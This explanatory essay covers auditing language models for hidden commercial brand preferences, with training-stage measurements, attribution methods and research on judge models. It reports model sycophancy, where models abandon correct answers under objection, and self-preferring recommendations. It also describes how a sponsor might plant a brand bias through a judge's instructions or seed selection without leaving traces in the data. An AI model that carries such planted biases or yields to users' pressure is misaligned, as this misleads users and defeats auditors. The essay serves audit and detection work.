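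Chance doesn't explain the gap. When Parikh split the "name" answers in half, the two halves agreed on the most common brand in every category. Answers from every major laboratory's models also shifted, mostly towards the same brands. If Brooks had a secret contract with one chatbot's operator, that chatbot's preference for Brooks would look much like other models' preference for it.

### Where the pick changes

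The open models OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B each come with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from every stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, the developer supplies pairs of answers to the same request and marks one as better, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. The last stage uses reinforcement learning.

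Parikh gave every checkpoint the same lists of three brands, asked which one it would pick, and measured the probability that each brand's name would come next. The table shows how often the picked brand beat the named one, averaged over the 26 categories where the panel's two brands differ.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Change in the last step (90% interval) |
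|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | about 76% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | 69% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | about 73% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Reinforcement learning left these figures almost unchanged. The base models already linked the recommended brands to advice. Tulu's base model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10.

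The preference data contains almost nothing that could have taught these picks directly. Parikh searched 260,000 preference pairs used for OLMo 3 for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The better answer named the picked brand first in three cases, and the worse answer did so in one. The search could not rule out indirect associations elsewhere in the data. The same training also changed choices that involve no brands. OLMo 3 7B's probability of choosing pesto as a sauce rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimization, while its probability of choosing ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

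Parikh suspects that the models used to judge which answers are better pass on their own brand preferences. For Tulu, that judge was GPT-4o. When GPT-4o's recommended brand differed from the base model's favourite, preference optimization moved Tulu's pick 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand (90% interval 2 to 14). This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the experiment used the current GPT-4o instead of the 2024 version that rated Tulu's data. A similar test on the two OLMo models, with Qwen 3 32B as the teacher, also found changes of only −4 and +3 points, both of which could be due to chance.

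The questions were also short and gave no personal context, so the picks may differ in real conversations. All three training pipelines come from one laboratory and share much of their recipe. The panel shows that models from other companies end up with similar preferences, but not whether they acquire them at the same stage.

### Which version counts as uninfluenced

As far as anyone knows, nobody paid for OLMo 3 7B's preference for brands like Brooks, but to an auditor it would look like well-hidden paid influence. An auditor who used the checkpoint before preference optimization as the baseline would record a 24-point shift towards identifiable companies, with no instruction in the prompt and almost no brand examples in the training data.

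Other baselines give other answers for the same model:

| Baseline | Apparent shift | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before preference optimization | 24 points | Counts a taste learned from ordinary preference data as commercial influence |
| Base model | About 18 points | Counts everything the model learned in becoming a chatbot |
| The same system with ads switched off | None | Misses every preference in the weights, bought or not |
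| A panel of other models | Little or none | Misses preferences that the models share, and flags harmless differences |
| Market shares | Depends on the market chosen | Counts every departure from sales figures as a tilt |

OLMo carries no ads, so the third row describes a hypothetical case in which an operator serves it beside labelled ads that don't affect its answers. Going back to the base model doesn't reliably reduce the shift either. It lowers the figure for OLMo 3.1 32B from 16 points to about 10 but raises Tulu's from 11 to 15.

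A panel of other models is the easiest baseline for an outsider to assemble, but it assumes that those models are independent. If several developers use the same judge model, their models may share its preferences. A payment that changed the judge's preferences could then shift all the models in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the change.

The training stage an auditor blames for a preference can also depend on whether the auditor measures the model's probabilities or counts its sampled answers. Parikh repeated the test on lists that the models had written themselves. Measured by probabilities, the picked brand's share in OLMo 3 7B rose from 37% to 51% during preference optimization. In sampled answers, it rose only from 34% to 36% during that stage, then reached 42% after reinforcement learning.

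The baseline that fits the definition is a model trained the same way but without the sponsor's contribution. Suppose a chain pays a developer to add 500 preference pairs, and the finished model picks the Alder in 80% of a set of comparisons. The checkpoint before preference optimization picks it in 52%, and a control model trained without the 500 pairs picks it in 76%. The sponsored pairs therefore added 4 percentage points, and the other 24 points of the increase came from the rest of the preference training. Only the developer can run this control, and only if someone knows which 500 pairs to leave out.

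### Famous names, popular names and American names

Language models favour well-known brands even when nothing else distinguishes the products. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating and description. One product in each list had a real brand name and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with the 10% expected if they were choosing evenly among the products.

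The preference was still weak. Chu and Hou estimate that, in comparisons of two products, either a rating advantage of 0.075 stars or a 7.3% discount was enough for an unknown brand to win half the time. But the results varied by model. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the unknown brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 83% with Gemini 3 Flash and 22% with Claude Sonnet.

This complicates the test in which an auditor swaps the names of two hotels. If the descriptions are the same, the model might choose a famous chain every time, and the chain might seem to have paid for the preference. That preference might almost disappear if one hotel had a slightly better rating. The auditor would have to know how strongly the model favours any familiar name before calling the Alder's advantage suspicious.

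Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, found a similar advantage in search-based assistants. They collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from GPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and measured a brand's popularity by how often people searched for it on Google. Among the brands the assistants mentioned, those in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Turning on web search barely changed the pattern. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it.

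To separate the effect of a brand's name from that of the product, Monaco and colleagues asked four models to rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. The page's average rank fell from 3.21 under its real brand to 3.65 under an invented one. Between two other real brands, the more popular one had no significant advantage. The ranking in this experiment therefore seems to have depended on whether the name had appeared in the model's training data.

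Models don't always recommend well-known brands, though. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, collected 1,200 recommendation lists from six models with web search off. Established brands such as L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer never appeared in the lists of hiking jackets, and a standard marketing measure of how readily consumers think of a brand was only weakly related to the brand's position in the lists. Google search interest predicted position best, and advertising spending added almost no predictive power once the researchers accounted for the other measures.

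The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Monaco and colleagues used Google searches as their measure of popularity. The weak result for advertising also doesn't prove that money played no part. A campaign may lead people to search for a brand and write about it, and models then learn from what people write. If the Alder's fame comes from thirty years of television commercials, the chain in a sense paid for it, though not to influence a chatbot.

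National origin matters as well. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 more than 2,000 questions on ten topics. To compare regions, they took the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers of recommendations:

log[(n₁ + 0.5) / (n₂ + 0.5)]

The 0.5 prevents division by zero when a region receives no recommendations. For hotel chains, the average for the United States against Europe was 1.17 in GPT-4o, so American chains appeared about e^1.17 ≈ 3.2 times as often as European ones. The ratio was 5.1 for Gemini and 3.3 for DeepSeek. Across all topics, DeepSeek leaned less towards the United States, and for weekend trips it preferred European cities.

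The researchers asked these questions in March 2025, and newer models may lean differently. Rienecker and colleagues also compared some results with market data, and their travel comparison shows how hard it is to choose a suitable baseline. They compared GPT-4o's top ten weekend destinations, nine of them in the United States, with a list of the cities that international travellers visit most, eight of them in Asia. But a person who asks in English for a weekend trip may well want somewhere within driving distance.

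### A company's own assistant

One preference that nobody paid for still serves an obvious commercial interest. In Parikh's panel, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%, a gap of 77 points. Models don't always favor their own company's products, though. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

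Part of a model's preference for itself may come from a single sentence in the system prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of positive and negative words and asked them to write one of two model names beside each word. In the ChatGPT web interface, GPT-4o matched the words in GPT's favour 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through OpenAI's API, the figures were 51% and 53%, close to chance.

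The version in the programming interface had no instruction stating which model it was. When Lehr and colleagues added a line identifying it as ChatGPT, the preference returned, at 91% and 94%. When the line identified it as the rival, it favoured the rival almost every time. The preference therefore depended on the identity the prompt assigned.

An auditor who used the programming interface as an ad-free stand-in for ChatGPT would find a very large tilt towards OpenAI. The cause could be a line that almost every assistant has, and that the company may have written only so that the chatbot could introduce itself. Word matching is also very different from giving advice, but Betley and colleagues found that models favour their makers in forecasts and job advice too.

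### Tracing a preference to its training data

If comparing versions can't separate a bought preference from a learned one, an auditor might look for the examples that taught it. Training-data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. The direct method is to remove an example z, train the model again, and measure the change:

f(θ without z) − f(θ)

Here f could be the log-probability of recommending the Alder, and θ is the model's weights. Doing this for 260,000 preference pairs would take 260,000 training runs, so researchers use approximations. *Influence functions* estimate the result from gradients, which give the direction in which to change the weights to make an answer more likely. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies them to preference pairs. Apart from a scaling factor, a pair's effect on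 the Alder is roughly

g_A · (g_w − g_l)

where g_A is the gradient for recommending the Alder, and g_w and g_l are the gradients for the better and worse answers in the pair. With only two weights, let g_A = (2, 1), g_w = (0.3, 0.1) and g_l = (0.1, 0.2). The difference between the answers is (0.2, −0.1), and the product is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Training on this pair makes the Alder more likely, even if both answers are about pruning roses.

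Checking these estimates takes a lot of computation. *dattri-LLM* (2026) compares several of them with retraining on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but uses only 512 training sequences of 128 tokens each, and more accurate settings took longer to run. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It trains one copy of the model towards an output and another away from it, then compares how well the two copies predict each training example. The method can trace style as well as facts, so it might help trace sponsored framing.

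Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that estimates of the resources attribution needs should include indexing the data, test runs and human inspection, as well as computing the scores. They also warn against reading too much into a high score, because finding that a document contributed to a behaviour doesn't establish which of its properties mattered, or that removing it would change the model.

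Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a small model to its training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. Suppressing the influence of particular tokens during training worked better than removing whole documents, reducing toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

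For the Alder, attribution would be most useful if a few thousand articles praising the hotel ranked highest. The developer could look up who supplied them, and might find either the magazine or the chain's marketing agency. The scores would not show whether anyone was paid, because payment happens outside the network. The auditor would also need the training data, which the developers of the leading chatbots don't publish.

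### When the preference comes from a judge

If a preference came from a judge model, attribution may find no training examples that show it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reported such a case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often OLMo 3 7B, one of the models in the brand study, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference optimization, although the data contained no examples of the behaviour.

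They scored the preference pairs with an attribution method whose developers had cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63% by removing 30,000 pairs. This time, removing as many as 60,000 pairs made no useful difference. The behaviour depended on which models had written the answers. In half the data, a large Qwen model that gives in easily wrote all the better answers, and a small one that rarely does wrote all the worse ones. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, and reversing its labels lowered the rate to 0.6%.

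The brand picks may be spread through the data in the same way. OLMo 3 7B went from choosing the picked brand 52% of the time to 76%, an increase in log-odds of ln(0.76/0.24) − ln(0.52/0.48) ≈ 1.07. If all 260,000 pairs contributed equally, each would add about 0.000004, far too little to stand out, and with 60,000 of them removed the model would still choose that brand about 71% of the time.

A judge can pass on a preference without writing any of the answers. In Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, a neutral model wrote sequences of numbers. A judge with an instruction to love cats, lions or pandas then scored each sequence by

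log P(sequence | biased instruction) − log P(sequence | neutral instruction)

For each request, the highest-scoring sequence was labelled the better answer and the lowest-scoring one the worse answer. Training on these pairs made the neutral model favour the judge's animal more, and training with the labels swapped made it favour the animal less. Each pair carries one bit of information, but ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 hotels.

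The effect was uneven and weakest for pandas. The judge and the student were copies of the same model, which makes this kind of transfer easier. Nobody has shown this transfer for a paid brand preference. But if it works for brands, a sponsor could pay for an instruction to the judge, and the training data would not need to mention a hotel.

Reading the dataset as a whole may work better than ranking its examples. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the system prompt s that best explains all the answers:

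minimise over s: average of −log P(answer | question, s)

In one method, researchers first learn a prompt made of vectors instead of words, then ask the model to put it into words and keep the sentences that best predict the data. On number sequences from a model with a favourite animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the animal. The method also worked on 25,000 real preference pairs that the researchers had selected for a hidden trait. On randomly chosen pairs, it almost always returned generic prompts.

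An auditor could hope to recover a prompt like "You love Alder hotels" from a dataset about gardening. But Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to carry a trait, and some of the prompts they recovered included invented details, such as strong opinions about carbohydrates. A single prompt may also capture only the strongest pattern in the data, and a small sponsorship would rarely be the strongest. The developer can check more directly by reading the judge's instructions, replacing the judge and training again.

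### Whether it matters who paid

On an effect-based view, any undisclosed tilt counts as hidden influence, whatever caused it. A traveller who pays €40 too much for the Alder loses the same €40 whether the chain bought the recommendation or a judge model happened to score chains higher. Rienecker and colleagues come close to this view when they say that the risks to competition deserve investigation whatever the market comparison shows. The US Federal Trade Commission's proposed reasoning on undisclosed steering is also close to it, since it doesn't depend on payment. An auditor can apply this view without seeing a contract.

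It is hard to decide what an unbiased answer would be. Monaco and colleagues propose that pages with equal content should receive equal ranks. By that standard, preferring a familiar hotel to an unknown one with the same description is a bias. Yet a careful travel agent might have the same preference, and the researchers note that established brands often have better quality control. If every learned preference counts as bias, all 102 models in the brand study are biased, and the finding doesn't help a regulator choose whom to investigate.

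An origin-based view counts a model's preference as commercial influence only if somebody paid for it or intended it. Qiu and Mei's definition is close to this view because it requires a commercial intervention. This view excludes the unpaid preference for Brooks. Under it, two models that give the same answers can deserve different treatment, just as the law already treats a newspaper's sincere hotel review differently from a paid one.

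If only payment counts, however, the rule is easy to get around. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model with different random seeds. The share of answers recommending the Alder averages 12%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between versions. The highest of ten such values is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer could pick the version an advertiser would like best and release a model that recommends the Alder in nearly 17% of answers. No sponsor would have touched the training data, and none of the examples in it would have been meant to promote the Alder.

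Including intent closes that gap, but the auditor then has to prove why the developer chose that version. The evidence would be in test results and internal messages, not in the weights. The same records would matter when a company's model recommends the company's own assistant, because they could show whether the company measured the bias before release. If it did and released the model anyway, it chose to keep the bias, even if the bias may have begun as an accident of training.
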